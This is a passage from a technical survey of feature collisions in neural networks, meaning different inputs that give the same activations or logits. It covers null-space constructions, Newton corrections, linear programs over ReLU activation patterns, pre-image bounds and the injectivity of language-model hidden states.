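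For ResNet-50, the initial surface was a simple blend of the four corner images, and it worked without further division in only 15.9% of cases. This fits the triangle results, since a flat or simple surface can leave a region that a more flexible one stays inside. Swaminathan and Akgün checked labels at sampled points and did not require high confidence. They also tested their method on an artificial region with a hole. It detected the hole when the radius was at least half a brightness level per pixel, but missed holes half that size or smaller.

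### Only one probability stays the same

Level Set Traversal preserves only the network's confidence in the reference example's class. The hidden activations can change completely, and so can the other 999 class probabilities, as long as their total stays about the same. Calling the final image a feature collision with the reference example, even an approximate one, therefore requires a separate comparison showing that the two images' activations match.

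The logits can also change a lot while the confidence stays high, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The stopping rule allows the confidence to drop by up to 20 percentage points, although Balasubramanian and colleagues rarely saw a drop that large. If the confidence starts below 0.7, such a drop can take it below 0.5, and another class could then become the prediction.

The same idea can preserve every logit. This means projecting d onto the null space of J, the Jacobian of the logits, just as the first-layer construction projects onto the null space of the weight matrix. Each step then requires 1,000 gradients instead of one. J changes along the way, so the logits still drift unless the steps are small or a correction brings them back.

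Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, use a related method to explore inputs that give the same full output. At each step, they compute the directions that leave the output unchanged to first order and follow one at random, without a target image. They describe the same trade-off over step size, since long steps leave the set of matching inputs and short ones take many iterations to move far. Their method finds these directions by decomposing a matrix with one row and one column per input value, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of that number. For a small vision transformer that classified handwritten digits, 1,000 steps took an average of 339 seconds per image. Level Set Traversal took about 102 seconds to run 400 steps on a batch of 100 ImageNet photographs, four times as long as an ordinary 100-step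 attack.

### Large changes without a look-alike

The image that the search moves towards determines what the final image shows. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) removes this target image and requires only that the final image be at least a given distance from the original and keep its predicted class. The search lowers the loss for that class and moves the image away from the original whenever the two are too close. On CIFAR-10, the pictures turned into coloured noise, but the network still assigned the original class about 100% confidence.

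Borji used a second, independently trained network as a rough stand-in for human judges. At the largest distance, this network recognised 48.5% of the altered pictures, compared with about 15% of pictures altered by random noise of the same size. The constructed changes therefore preserved more of the recognisable content than random noise did. A pilot with five people found a gap between human and network accuracy, but the pilot was too small to confirm the difference between constructed changes and random noise.

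## Collisions when inputs can take only discrete values

The constructions so far let a pixel take any value in its range. But image files usually store each pixel value as one of 256 brightness levels, and a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. Such inputs can't be changed by arbitrary amounts, so a collision that is easy to write down in real numbers may have no counterpart among the allowed inputs.

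### Why null directions miss the allowed values

Suppose a unit computes 0.61x + 0.79y, where x and y are whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. Its null direction is (0.79, −0.61), and the smallest step along it that changes both pixels by whole numbers is (79, −61). After any shorter step, the pixels must be rounded to whole levels, which usually changes the unit's output.

Trained weights have about seven significant digits. For a unit with weights 0.6123457 and 0.7905693, the smallest whole-number step that leaves the weighted sum unchanged is (7,905,693, −6,123,457), which is far outside the range of pixel values. No two stored inputs therefore collide, even though the unit still has a null direction.

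More collisions are possible when a layer has many more input pixels than units, because many small pixel changes can cancel out. But finding changes that cancel exactly means searching over whole numbers, a problem that singular value decomposition does not solve.

### Saving a collision as an 8-bit image

The simplest approach is to construct the collision in real numbers and then round it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. Rounding moves a pixel value by at most 0.002 and typically by about 0.001.

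A unit with weight vector w multiplies each of these errors by a weight and adds the results. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the pre-activation typically changes by about 0.001 × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the worst case, all the errors push in the same direction, and the change could reach 0.054 × ‖w‖ for a patch with 768 values. Inputs are usually also divided by a standard deviation of about 0.23, which raises the typical change to about 0.005 times the length of the stored weight vector.

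For a weight vector of length 1, a change of 0.001 is about 10,000 times the single-precision residue of 10⁻⁷ in a null-space collision, and a trillion times the double-precision residue of 10⁻¹⁵. Cameras round ordinary photographs in the same way, so the predicted class usually stays the same, but the logits generally no longer match to machine precision.

### Collisions that must exist between stored images

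A stored ImageNet image has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or 1,204,224 bits in total. A list of 1,000 single-precision logits has 32,000 bits. There are therefore 2^1,204,224 possible images but at most 2^32,000 possible lists of logits, so some images must have exactly the same logits. On average, at least 2^1,172,224 images share each list that the network produces.

These stored logits may be equal only because of rounding, unlike those in an exact collision. Without rounding, the counting argument fails, because a finite number of images could all have different real-valued logits.

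Counting also shows that some colliding images look identical to people. Changing each pixel value by at most one level gives at least 2^150,528 versions of any photograph, and some of these versions must share their logits. Other colliding images must differ by more than 100 levels in at least one pixel value, because only about 2^1,151,700 images are within 100 levels of a given image in every pixel value, which is too few to contain an average-sized group of colliding images. But nearly all possible images look like noise, so this second result does not guarantee a collision between two recognisable photographs.

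In the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, each input patch has 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, and its single-precision output also has 192 × 32 = 6,144 bits. Some single-precision codes represent infinity or invalid results, so there are fewer usable outputs than possible patches, and at least two patches must collide. A 16-bit output has 3,072 fewer bits than the patch, so many more patches must collide.

If a classifier's logits behaved like random 32,000-bit codes, finding two images with the same logits by chance would require trying about 2^16,000 of them.

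### A random one-layer network as a hash function

Cryptographers look for functions whose collisions must exist but are too hard to find. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues asked in two papers whether a one-layer network could be such a function. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The network multiplies x by a random matrix A with m rows, and an activation function turns each of the m pre-activations into +1 or −1. In the first paper, x stands for the network's weights and A for its data, but the mathematics is the same.

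Whether collisions exist depends on the ratio α = m/n, where n is the number of binary inputs and m is the number of binary outputs. If α is below 1, there are more possible input vectors than output vectors, so collisions must exist. They can also occur by chance when α is higher. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti and colleagues use a square-wave activation, which switches between +1 and −1 at regular intervals of length δ. When δ is very small, two unrelated input vectors give the same value for each output with probability one half. There are about 2^(2n) pairs of input vectors, and each pair matches on all m outputs with probability 2^(−m), so the expected number of collisions is about 2^(2n−m). Collisions between unrelated input vectors should therefore exist until α reaches 2. Exhaustive searches with n from 14 to 24 agreed closely with the predicted limits.

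Starting from a random x and flipping one entry at a time until the output returns to its original value fails to find a collision, because even one flip changes too many outputs. Each flip shifts every pre-activation by about 1/√n, so it changes any given output with probability about 1/√n. With αn outputs, about α√n of them change, and the probability that none changes is about e^(−aα√n), where a depends on δ. If n = 10,000 and aα = 1, this probability is e^(−100), and the expected number of collisions among the 10,000 possible flips is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Allowing any fixed number of flips does not help when n is large.

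There are 2^10,000 possible inputs, so some of them still collide with an input that differs in only one entry. But a randomly chosen input will almost never be one of these. For discrete inputs, it therefore matters whether the searcher can choose both inputs or has to match a given reference example.

Each candidate has only a tiny chance of matching, but far from the starting point there are exponentially many candidates, which makes up for it. Benedetti and colleagues searched this region with reinforced approximate message passing, which keeps an estimate of each entry and repeatedly adjusts all the estimates to fit the required outputs. With δ = 0.6, it found collisions up to α ≈ 0.15. The number of steps grew as a power of n, and the exponent rose as α approached this value.

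### When finding a collision may be hard

The argument that collisions (pairs of inputs with the same output) are hard to find at higher α rests on the overlap gap property. This property means that, above a certain α, there are very unlikely to be five collisions that all have a particular intermediate degree of similarity to one another.

Such a gap prevents stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when A changes slightly, from finding collisions. If one gradually replaced A with a new random matrix, a stable algorithm's answer would move gradually from one collision to an unrelated one. Along the way, its similarity to the first collision would have to take values that the gap rules out.

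Benedetti and colleagues place the gap at α ≈ 0.9 for δ = 0.6 and inputs that differ in half their entries. Their message-passing search fails between α = 0.15 and 0.9, but the calculation with five collisions predicts no gap in that range. For very small δ, the gap begins at α ≈ 0.77, although collisions exist up to α = 2. This calculation assumes a symmetry that they verified only for sets of two collisions.

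A gap also doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. The solutions of some systems of linear equations have similar gaps, but Gaussian elimination solves those systems quickly.

The gap does not always apply to inputs that are nearly identical. Benedetti and colleagues therefore propose first passing each message through an error-correcting code, which turns different messages into inputs that differ in many places. They conjecture that, for suitable settings, the code and the network together form a collision-resistant hash function.

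In *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, Benedetti and colleagues proved results in both directions. Their CollisionFinder procedure works for activations that are constant above some threshold κ. It pushes every pre-activation of two inputs, x and y, above κ, so all the outputs match:

1. Give x and y opposite signs in the first block of entries, so that they differ there.
2. Give them the same sign in each later entry, chosen to raise the pre-activations that are still low for either input. The lowest ones get the most weight in this choice.
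3. Use the last entries to raise the few units that are still too low.

The procedure is an online algorithm, which fixes each entry using only the weights for that entry and earlier ones. Benedetti and colleagues prove that it succeeds with constant probability if α and the fraction of differing entries are small enough and κ is at most a constant times 1/√α.

A simple estimate explains the 1/√α. The weights have variance 1/n, so the m weights for one entry have a random sum with average size about 0.8√(m/n). Choosing the entry's sign to match the sign of this sum makes its contribution positive, which raises the average pre-activation by about 0.8/√(mn). Over n entries, the average pre-activation can rise to about 0.8/√α, or 2.5 when α = 0.1.

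In simulations with up to 2,600 inputs, a version of the procedure nearly always succeeded at α = 0.16 and κ = 0.03, but its success rate quickly fell towards zero at α = 0.30 and κ = 0.09. Benedetti and colleagues interpret their simulations as evidence that success depends on κ√α. However, κ = 0.09 is far below the estimate of 1.46 for α = 0.30, so the threshold alone is unlikely to explain the failure, and some units probably fell too far behind the average.

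The same procedure works for a random ReLU layer without biases if one reverses all the signs in x and y. Every pre-activation is then negative, so the layer outputs all zeros for both inputs. This collision is exact, but it gives little information about which features the layer fails to distinguish.

In the hard case, each unit's activation switches sign at an odd number of random points between −κ and κ. If κ is at least a constant times 1/√α and there are enough switching points, every online algorithm has an exponentially small chance of finding two colliding inputs that differ in a fixed fraction of their entries. The proof requires a number of switching points that grows exponentially with 1/α. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm of any kind can find such collisions when α is close enough to 1.

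The difficulty of finding collisions depends on the activation, as two simpler activations show. If the activation records only the sign of each pre-activation, message passing is expected to find collisions for α up to about 1.1. If it records whether the pre-activation is between −κ and κ, the difficulty is unknown in some cases, such as κ ≈ 0.675 and α ≈ 0.9.

### Why language models rarely have exact collisions

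A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models discussed here are transformers that process tokens from left to right. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last token's state in the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token, so two prompts for which this state is identical would form a feature collision.

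Nikolaou and colleagues proved that such collisions almost never exist in real arithmetic. Their theorem covers a model with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution. After any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, all prompts have different last states with probability 1. The proof has four steps:

1. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their last states is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
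2. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. For example, an attention head can pick out the first token where they differ.
3. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make any pair collide also form a set of measure zero. Random initial weights avoid this set with probability 1.
4. A gradient descent step cannot move a set of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero, so the trained weights avoid it too.

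The theorem requires smooth activation functions. Suppose one unit multiplies its input by a weight w, and compare the inputs 1 and 2. With ReLU, both outputs are 0 for every negative w. With GELU, the outputs are equal only at w = 0 and w ≈ −0.51, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling either value. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models and found that all used real-analytic activations.

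The argument also applies to inputs other than text, such as stored images. For any two different stored images x and x′, the weight matrices W that satisfy W(x − x′) = 0 form a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of stored images, so almost every weight matrix maps different images to different pre-activations, even if the matrix has a large null space.

### Positions and training

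The proof describes a model that adds a learned vector for each position in the prompt. GPT-2 does this, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions. Many newer models, including Llama and Mistral, instead use rotary encodings, which affect only how strongly each token attends to the others.

Models that rely only on rotary encodings for position can have exact collisions. Attention takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1, and rotary encodings affect only those weights. If a prompt repeats a single token, all the items in the average are the same, so the weights do not matter. The model therefore gives the same last state whether the token appears once or ten times. Many models use a special starting token, which prevents this collision by making the first item different.

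In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theory to every layer and allows for such cases. At each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all weights, or almost all weights keep every pair apart. The result also covers an idealised version of Adam, the usual training method for large models. It does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, which are both common, and von Strauss leaves their effect on injectivity open.

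### What the collision tests can show

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 passages of text and code and compared the last states of about 5 billion pairs. The smallest distance in the final layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.27 for Mistral-7B. The closest pairs they examined were mostly pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

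In a second test, they took the 10 prompts with the closest final states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For Gemma 3-1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. Prompts that led to the same next word did not collide either. They put 10,000 different openings before an unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, and the models predicted "dog" every time, but the smallest distance between final states was 3.49 for Mistral-7B and 6.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. In image classifier terms, these prompts have the same predicted class but different features.

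These tests suggest that accidental collisions between ordinary prompts are unlikely, but they cannot show that no collisions exist. A good cryptographic hash function would pass the same tests, even though it must have collisions. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore considers a model invertible only if someone can find a practical way to recover its input.

Nikolaou and colleagues offer one such method, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying possible tokens until the model reproduces the observed hidden state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. SIPIT needs the hidden states of all the tokens. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes it as recovering a prompt from the last state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues left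 an efficient method for that problem to future work.

Other papers have extended the theorem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts also almost surely give different next-token probabilities. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) concludes that steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states directly, almost surely creates states that no prompt can produce. Editing a hidden state is therefore not a way to build a collision between prompts.

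### Finite precision and long prompts

The theorem assumes that a hidden state can hold real numbers of unlimited precision. Suppose instead that the last state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits to specify. A prompt of 3,855 tokens then takes 65,535 bits, which fits in the state, but one of 3,856 takes 65,552, which doesn't. Some prompts of 3,856 tokens must therefore have identical last states, whatever the weights are.

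Most of the prompts in this count are random strings of tokens. If only 16 choices for each token made sense, meaningful text would carry 4 bits per token, and the counting argument would guarantee a collision between meaningful prompts only beyond 16,384 tokens.

If two prompts share the same last state, they give the same next-token probabilities, but the models may still continue them differently because later tokens can also depend on the states of earlier ones. Together, those states hold more bits as the prompt gets longer, while the capacity of the last state stays fixed. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) bound the number of whole prompts a model can distinguish. If each token's vector has d numbers between −r and r, and the model cannot distinguish differences smaller than ε, it can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)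 prompts of m vectors.

The effect of rounding also depends on whether it is applied to weights or activations. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of several models in 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. Rounding weights changes the network but does not directly merge its states. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models, and found no collisions among the sampled prompts at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

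Long prompts can bring states close together even before rounding. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) bounds the distance between the last states of two prompts that share a long text and end in the same token. The bound is inversely proportional to the length of the shared text. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) explains that this happens because, in a fixed model, the attention weight that a token can place on any one earlier token eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of tokens.

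If a layer spreads its attention evenly over 100,000 tokens, changing one token's contribution by 1 moves the average by 0.00001. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 or 0.008 apart, depending on the format, so rounding can erase the change. But trained models can focus their attention on one token. If its attention score is 15 higher than all the others, it receives about 97% of the attention among 100,000 tokens, because e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million. The bounds may therefore matter only for much longer prompts.

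Studies of trained models report different effects of prompt length on the distance between states. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances between states in GPT-2 Small and Gemma rose over short prompts and then levelled off. Von Strauss found that separation in the hardest cases shrank as prompts became longer, but measured it as distance divided by the number of differing tokens. Longer prompts can differ in more places, so this ratio can fall even if the states do not get closer.

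## Making an approximate collision exact, and comparing the methods

When pixels can take any value in their range, an approximate collision is often a good starting point for finding an exact one. Gradient descent may need thousands of steps to remove the remaining mismatch, while Newton's method can often reduce it to rounding error in a few. For ReLU networks, one can also write the exact match as linear conditions and solve them directly.

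### The smallest correction

Let F(x) be the outputs for the current image x, let t be the outputs for the reference example, and let e = t − F(x) be the remaining difference. For a small change Δ to the image,

F(x + Δ) ≈ F(x) + JΔ,

where J is the Jacobian of the outputs. The change cancels the difference to first order if JΔ = e. An image has far more pixels than a classifier has logits, so many changes satisfy this equation. If the rows of J are independent, the smallest one is

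Δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e.

Multiplying Δ by J gives e, so Δ is a solution. Any other solution has the form Δ + n, where Jn = 0. Since Δ is a weighted sum of the rows of J, it is perpendicular to n, so adding n makes the change longer.

The matrix Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of J. Newton's method applies the correction, recomputes J and e, and repeats. With a single output, J has one row, the gradient g, so the formula becomes Δ = eg/‖g‖².

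Suppose the output is f(x, y) = xy and the target is 2. At the point (1, 1.8), the output is 1.8, so e = 0.2. The gradient is (y, x) = (1.8, 1), and its squared length is 4.24. The correction is therefore

(0.2 / 4.24) × (1.8, 1) ≈ (0.085, 0.047),

which moves the point to about (1.085, 1.847). The output there is about 2.004, so one step has cut the error from 0.2 to 0.004. A second step cuts it to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a third to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Near a solution, each error is roughly proportional to the square of the one before.

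The first step also proves that an exact solution exists. The output changes continuously from below 2 at the starting point to above 2 at the new one, so it must equal 2 somewhere on the line between them. This argument works for any continuous network with one output, but not for several outputs at once.

If the outputs depend linearly on the input, one Newton step is enough. The matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) maps the image (5, 1, 0) to (5, 1), and one step towards the target (4, 5) gives (3, 4, 1), the image that gradient descent only approached. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, prove in general that for a linear function with independent rows, the step leads to the nearest input with the desired output.

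### When the correction fails

Atzmon and colleagues used 10 to 20 of these steps to place points on the decision boundaries of classifiers and on surfaces that a network represents. They found that the method usually reaches the target, though this is not guaranteed, and that the result can be far from the starting point.

The product xy shows how this happens. At (0.1, 0.1), the gradient is so small that the formula changes each number by 9.95. The output jumps from 0.01 to about 101, and the error grows from 1.99 to 99. Bradshaw corrects this kind of overshoot by halving the step until the error falls. Here, three halvings lead to about (1.34, 1.34), where the output is 1.81.

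With several outputs, directions with small singular values cause the same problem. Cancelling a difference of 0.01 along a direction with a singular value of 0.001 requires a change of length 10 to the image. The small mismatch left after gradient descent tends to lie along these directions, so removing it can visibly change the image. The corrected image therefore needs to be compared with the look-alike again.

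A small change to the image cannot always eliminate the mismatch. For example, the second convolution of CaffeNet has more activations than the image has pixel values, so such a change generally cannot set all of them to their targets. The pseudoinverse then gives a least-squares fit, and the error levels off above zero. Like gradient descent, the method also stalls if every unit that could reduce the mismatch is switched off.

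### One output or a thousand

Bradshaw uses the correction to find transformed inputs that leave one output unchanged. The main experiment uses a network that predicts a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. The algorithm chooses a rotation that leaves the prediction unchanged to first order, then applies Newton's method to remove the error that builds up over a large rotation. Bradshaw estimates that this takes three to five steps, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network, or roughly ten model evaluations.

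For one molecule, the algorithm found rotations of 45° and 189° that changed the prediction by about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁰ electronvolts, while the best of 10,000 random rotations changed it by 0.19. Finding 100 suitable rotations took 2,935 passes, or about 29 each, which is more than the estimate but still little computation. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, so these collisions are not errors, but they show how precisely the method can match a single number.

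The same correction works on pixels. For example, after Level Set Traversal has moved a goose photograph towards a terrier, a few Newton steps could return the confidence in "goose" to its original value.

Matching all 1,000 logits takes much more computation, because each backward pass gives only one row of J, so each Newton step needs 1,000 backward passes. For an image of 150,528 values, J takes up about 0.6 gigabytes in single precision. Once J is computed, solving the 1,000 equations is easy. Five steps would take about 5,000 backward passes, compared with the 3,000 gradient steps that Jacobsen and colleagues used to match the logits of ResNet-152. This is practical for a single image, and the match should be far better if the method converges.

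Software that computes only the products of J with chosen vectors avoids storing J itself. *Jackpot* (Munier, Soubies and Weiss, 2025) uses this approach to explore inputs whose whole list of outputs stays within a stated tolerance of the reference's. Its algorithm finds the few directions that affect the outputs least, steps along them, and then adjusts the input in the remaining directions to reduce the mismatch. It stops following a direction when the mismatch exceeds the tolerance or the input has moved too far.

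Suppose the output is x² + y² and the reference is (1, 0). The direction that affects the output least is (0, 1). A step of 0.6 in that direction leads to (1, 0.6), where the output is 1.36. Reducing the first number to 0.8 brings the output back to 1. This procedure can cover only the half of the circle x² + y² = 1 nearest the reference, because after a step longer than 1, no change to the first number can bring the output back to 1. Munier and colleagues describe their method as local for this reason.

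They tested it on problems such as estimating the masses of planets, where only a few directions have little effect on the output. An ImageNet classifier has at least 149,528 such directions around almost every image, so a map of two or three of them would show only a very small part of the set.

### Solving for a match within one activation pattern

ReLU networks offer another route to an exact match. Once one fixes which units are active, the whole network becomes an affine function, F(x) = Ax + c. An input with that activation pattern and the target output t must satisfy four kinds of condition:

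- Ax + c = t;
- the pre-activation of every active unit is at least zero;
- the pre-activation of every inactive unit is at most zero;
- every pixel is within its permitted range.

All of these constraints are linear. Minimising the largest pixel change subject to them is a linear program, and minimising the squared distance to a look-alike is a convex quadratic program. Existing software can solve both and, if no solution exists, prove it. Max-pooling can be handled the same way by also fixing which value in each group is the largest.

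In a small network with two inputs between 0 and 5, let the output be

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(y − 2).

The reference example (4.1, 0) gives 3.1, and a heuristic search has found (0.9, 5), which gives 3. Only the second unit is active at (0.9, 5), so the output is y − 2. A match with this pattern needs y = 5.1, which is outside the range, so the program has no solution. With both units active, the conditions are x + y = 6.1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2. The permitted input closest to (0.9, 5) is then (1.1, 5), which gives exactly 0.1 + 3 = 3.1.

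Newton's method would have missed this solution. At (0.9, 5), the gradient is (0, 1), so the correction moves only y and gives (0.9, 5.1). The linear program also misses the solution if one tries only the starting pattern. Trying other patterns requires choosing which units to switch, and those with pre-activations close to zero are a reasonable first choice.

The two methods also agree when a Newton step stays within the activation pattern where it began, because the network is linear along the step and the match is exact in real arithmetic. Checking that no unit has switched on or off is therefore enough to prove that the match is exact, apart from rounding.

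The size of the network limits this approach because each ReLU unit adds an inequality. The problem is small for the MNIST network that Li and colleagues used, which has 784 input pixels and 512 hidden units. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU units for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. GELU units and attention layers do not become linear when the activation pattern is fixed, so the method does not work beyond the first layer of most vision transformers.

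### Computing the whole pre-image

Solving one pattern gives a colliding input if that pattern contains one. Computing a whole pre-image requires covering every pattern, but it can also prove that no input gives a certain output. Forets and Schilling computed the set of inputs for which their small parabola-approximating network would output a negative number. The set was empty, which showed that the network never outputs one. The same method could show that a reference example has no collisions, if its pre-image contained only the example itself.

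*An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) also gives an exact method for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, but concludes that it is impractical for large ones because its running time is exponential. The difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing an exact pre-image is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

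Researchers therefore compute bounds on the pre-image instead. *PREMAP* (2024) restricts the inputs to a box, which for an image can be the permitted range of each pixel. It then looks for regions of the box that provably give the desired kind of output. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, describe an improved version, PREMAP2, which works as follows:

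1. Replace each uncertain ReLU with linear bounds. If a unit's pre-activation v is between −1 and 3, for example, the line 0.75(v + 1) is never below ReLU(v).
2. Combine these into linear bounds on the network's output. If the output must be at least zero and its lower bound is 2x − 3, every input in the box with x ≥ 1.5 qualifies.
3. Split the box into the inputs where a chosen unit is active and those where it is inactive. The ReLU is exactly linear in each part, so the bounds become tighter.
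4. Repeat until the certified regions cover enough of the pre-image, as estimated from random samples.

The result is an inner bound, a region in which every input qualifies. Upper bounds used in the same way give an outer bound, which contains every qualifying input. An inner bound on a region of collisions would be stronger evidence than the 2,000 random mixtures that Li and colleagues tested, because it would cover every input in the region.

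PREMAP2 cannot yet do this for ordinary photographs. Björklund and colleagues tested it on images of 32 × 32 pixels and let only a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels change. That is at most 108 colour values, compared with 150,528 in an ImageNet image. The networks had three or four layers, and each run had a ten-minute limit.

These methods also suit loose matches better than close ones. Inputs that share a predicted class often fill a large part of the box, while inputs that closely match every logit fill almost none of it. If each of ten logits had to fall within a given 1% of its usual range, and the logits were independent, only one input in 10²⁰ would qualify. PREMAP2 estimates volumes from about 2,000 samples at a time, and those samples would almost certainly include no such input.

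*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives up certainty to scale. It uses random decision trees to propose regions and further sampling to refine them. It gives statistical guarantees about how much of a region lies in the pre-image and how much of the pre-image the regions cover, so a region that passes could still contain some inputs that do not collide.

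### Checking a claimed collision

Whatever method produced it, a colliding image should go through the same checks:

1. Name the layer or outputs that match, and report the largest remaining difference along with the typical difference between ordinary images.
2. Measure the distance from the constructed image to both the reference example and the look-alike. An image that has barely moved from the reference shows little. One that is almost identical to the look-alike is a small-perturbation adversarial example, even if its logits match exactly.
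3. Confirm that every pixel is within its permitted range. If the claim concerns image files, save the image, load it again and repeat the comparison, because rounding to 8 bits usually breaks an exact match.
4. Repeat the calculation in double precision to see whether rounding explains any remaining difference.
5. Ask several people who have not seen the reference example or the look-alike what the constructed image shows.
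6. Run both images through a second, independently trained network.

The first four checks establish whether the network maps two valid inputs to the same result. The fifth concerns what the images show, and a collision can be exact even if nobody recognises the constructed image. The sixth tests how much the result depends on one set of weights, and failing it does not cast doubt on the original collision.

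Bradshaw's experiments show how much the outcome of the sixth check depends on the level of match. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights predicted the energies of molecules. Rotations that changed the first network's prediction by a median of only 1.8 × 10⁻¹² electronvolts changed the second network's by a median of 401 electronvolts, about as much as random rotations did. About 3% of the rotations passed for both networks at a tolerance of 0.01, but those rotations were so small that they hardly changed the input.

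Predicted classes transferred much more often. For handwritten digits drawn on a sphere, a rotation that kept one classifier's prediction also kept the other's 76% of the time, compared with 11% for random rotations. Bradshaw then tried to preserve the difference between two logits to within 0.1. The chosen rotations did so 44.0% of the time on the network they came from, but only 1.4% of the time on the other. Saying that a collision "transfers" therefore means little without specifying whether the class, the logits or the hidden activations matched on the second network.

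### The same network, different methods

A match at one level is also a match at every later level, so the closest match to a given look-alike is at least as close at later levels as at earlier ones. But it is usually harder to find.

The exact methods are well suited to the MNIST network of Li and colleagues, whose first layer has at least 528 null directions. Moving a digit along any of these directions, while keeping its pixels within the allowed range, gives an exact collision without a search. Their heuristic search found only approximate collisions at the same layer.

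Accounting for ReLU leaves more freedom, because inactive units only have to stay inactive. If only 100 of the 256 units are active for a particular digit, an exact match leaves at least 684 dimensions free. Finding the image that meets these conditions and is closest to a chosen look-alike is a quadratic program with 784 unknowns, which an ordinary laptop can solve. Matching only the ten logits would leave even more freedom, but those conditions are linear only within one activation pattern of the whole network.

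It is less certain how convincing the images would look. Li and Short hid digits in a network whose first layer had 32 units, and Behrmann and colleagues obtained images resembling other digits with 100 units. A layer of 256 units can preserve more of the reference example, so traces of that example may be easier to see.

The heuristic method outperforms the exact one on VGG-16. Ozbulak and colleagues report a nullity of 0 for its first layer, so the Null-space search finds no collisions there. Li and colleagues nevertheless found approximate collisions at fc6, the first fully connected layer.

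The two results are compatible because a zero-dimensional null space rules out one cause of collisions at one layer, while fc6 reduces the whole image to 4,096 numbers. The network is linear around almost every image, so at least 150,528 − 4,096 = 146,432 independent directions leave those numbers unchanged until some unit switches on or off. Exact collisions at fc6 therefore exist, but finding one that looks very different from the reference example still requires a search.

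The images that Li and colleagues found would be natural starting points for Newton's method. Only the units that are active for the reference example need exact values, so if 1,000 of the 4,096 were active, each step would need about 1,000 backward passes, the same number as for the logits. Li and colleagues did not try this, so it is unknown whether their images would still look the same afterwards.

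### The methods side by side

The table lists the guarantee that each method gives in real arithmetic.

| Method | What it guarantees | Which networks qualify | Access and computation | Typical image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space search (Ozbulak and colleagues) | Equal first-layer outputs | Those whose first layer has null directions for whole images | First-layer weights, one matrix decomposition | Reference example under patterned noise | No null directions, or overlapping patches that disagree |
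| Closest null-space image (Li and Short) | Equal first-layer outputs | The same, preferably with few first-layer units | The same, plus a projection or quadratic program | Look-alike with traces of the reference | Strong traces, or pixels out of range |
| Linear or quadratic program (Behrmann and colleagues) | Equal activations or logits, if a solution exists | Small ReLU networks, or the first layer of larger ones | All weights up to the matched layer, one program per pattern | Close to the chosen look-alike, if the conditions allow it | No solution in the chosen pattern |
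| Metameric sampling (Jacobsen and colleagues) | Equal logits | Bijective networks | Full network, two forward runs and one inverse run | Usually resembles the look-alike | Unnatural image, or pixels out of range |
| Feature matching (Sabour and colleagues, Feather and colleagues) | No match | Almost any network with usable gradients | Gradients, often thousands of steps | Resembles the starting photograph, or noise | Search stalls with a mismatch left |
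| Search for a region (Li and colleagues) | No match from the search itself | Networks with a ReLU layer | Gradients, one search per corner | Starting image with fine changes, or a blend of patches | Poorly matched corners, or mixtures that fail at deeper layers |
| Level Set Traversal (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | Confidence at most 0.2 below the reference's | Classifiers with usable gradients | Gradients, up to 400 steps | Nearly identical to the look-alike | Other outputs and hidden activations differ |
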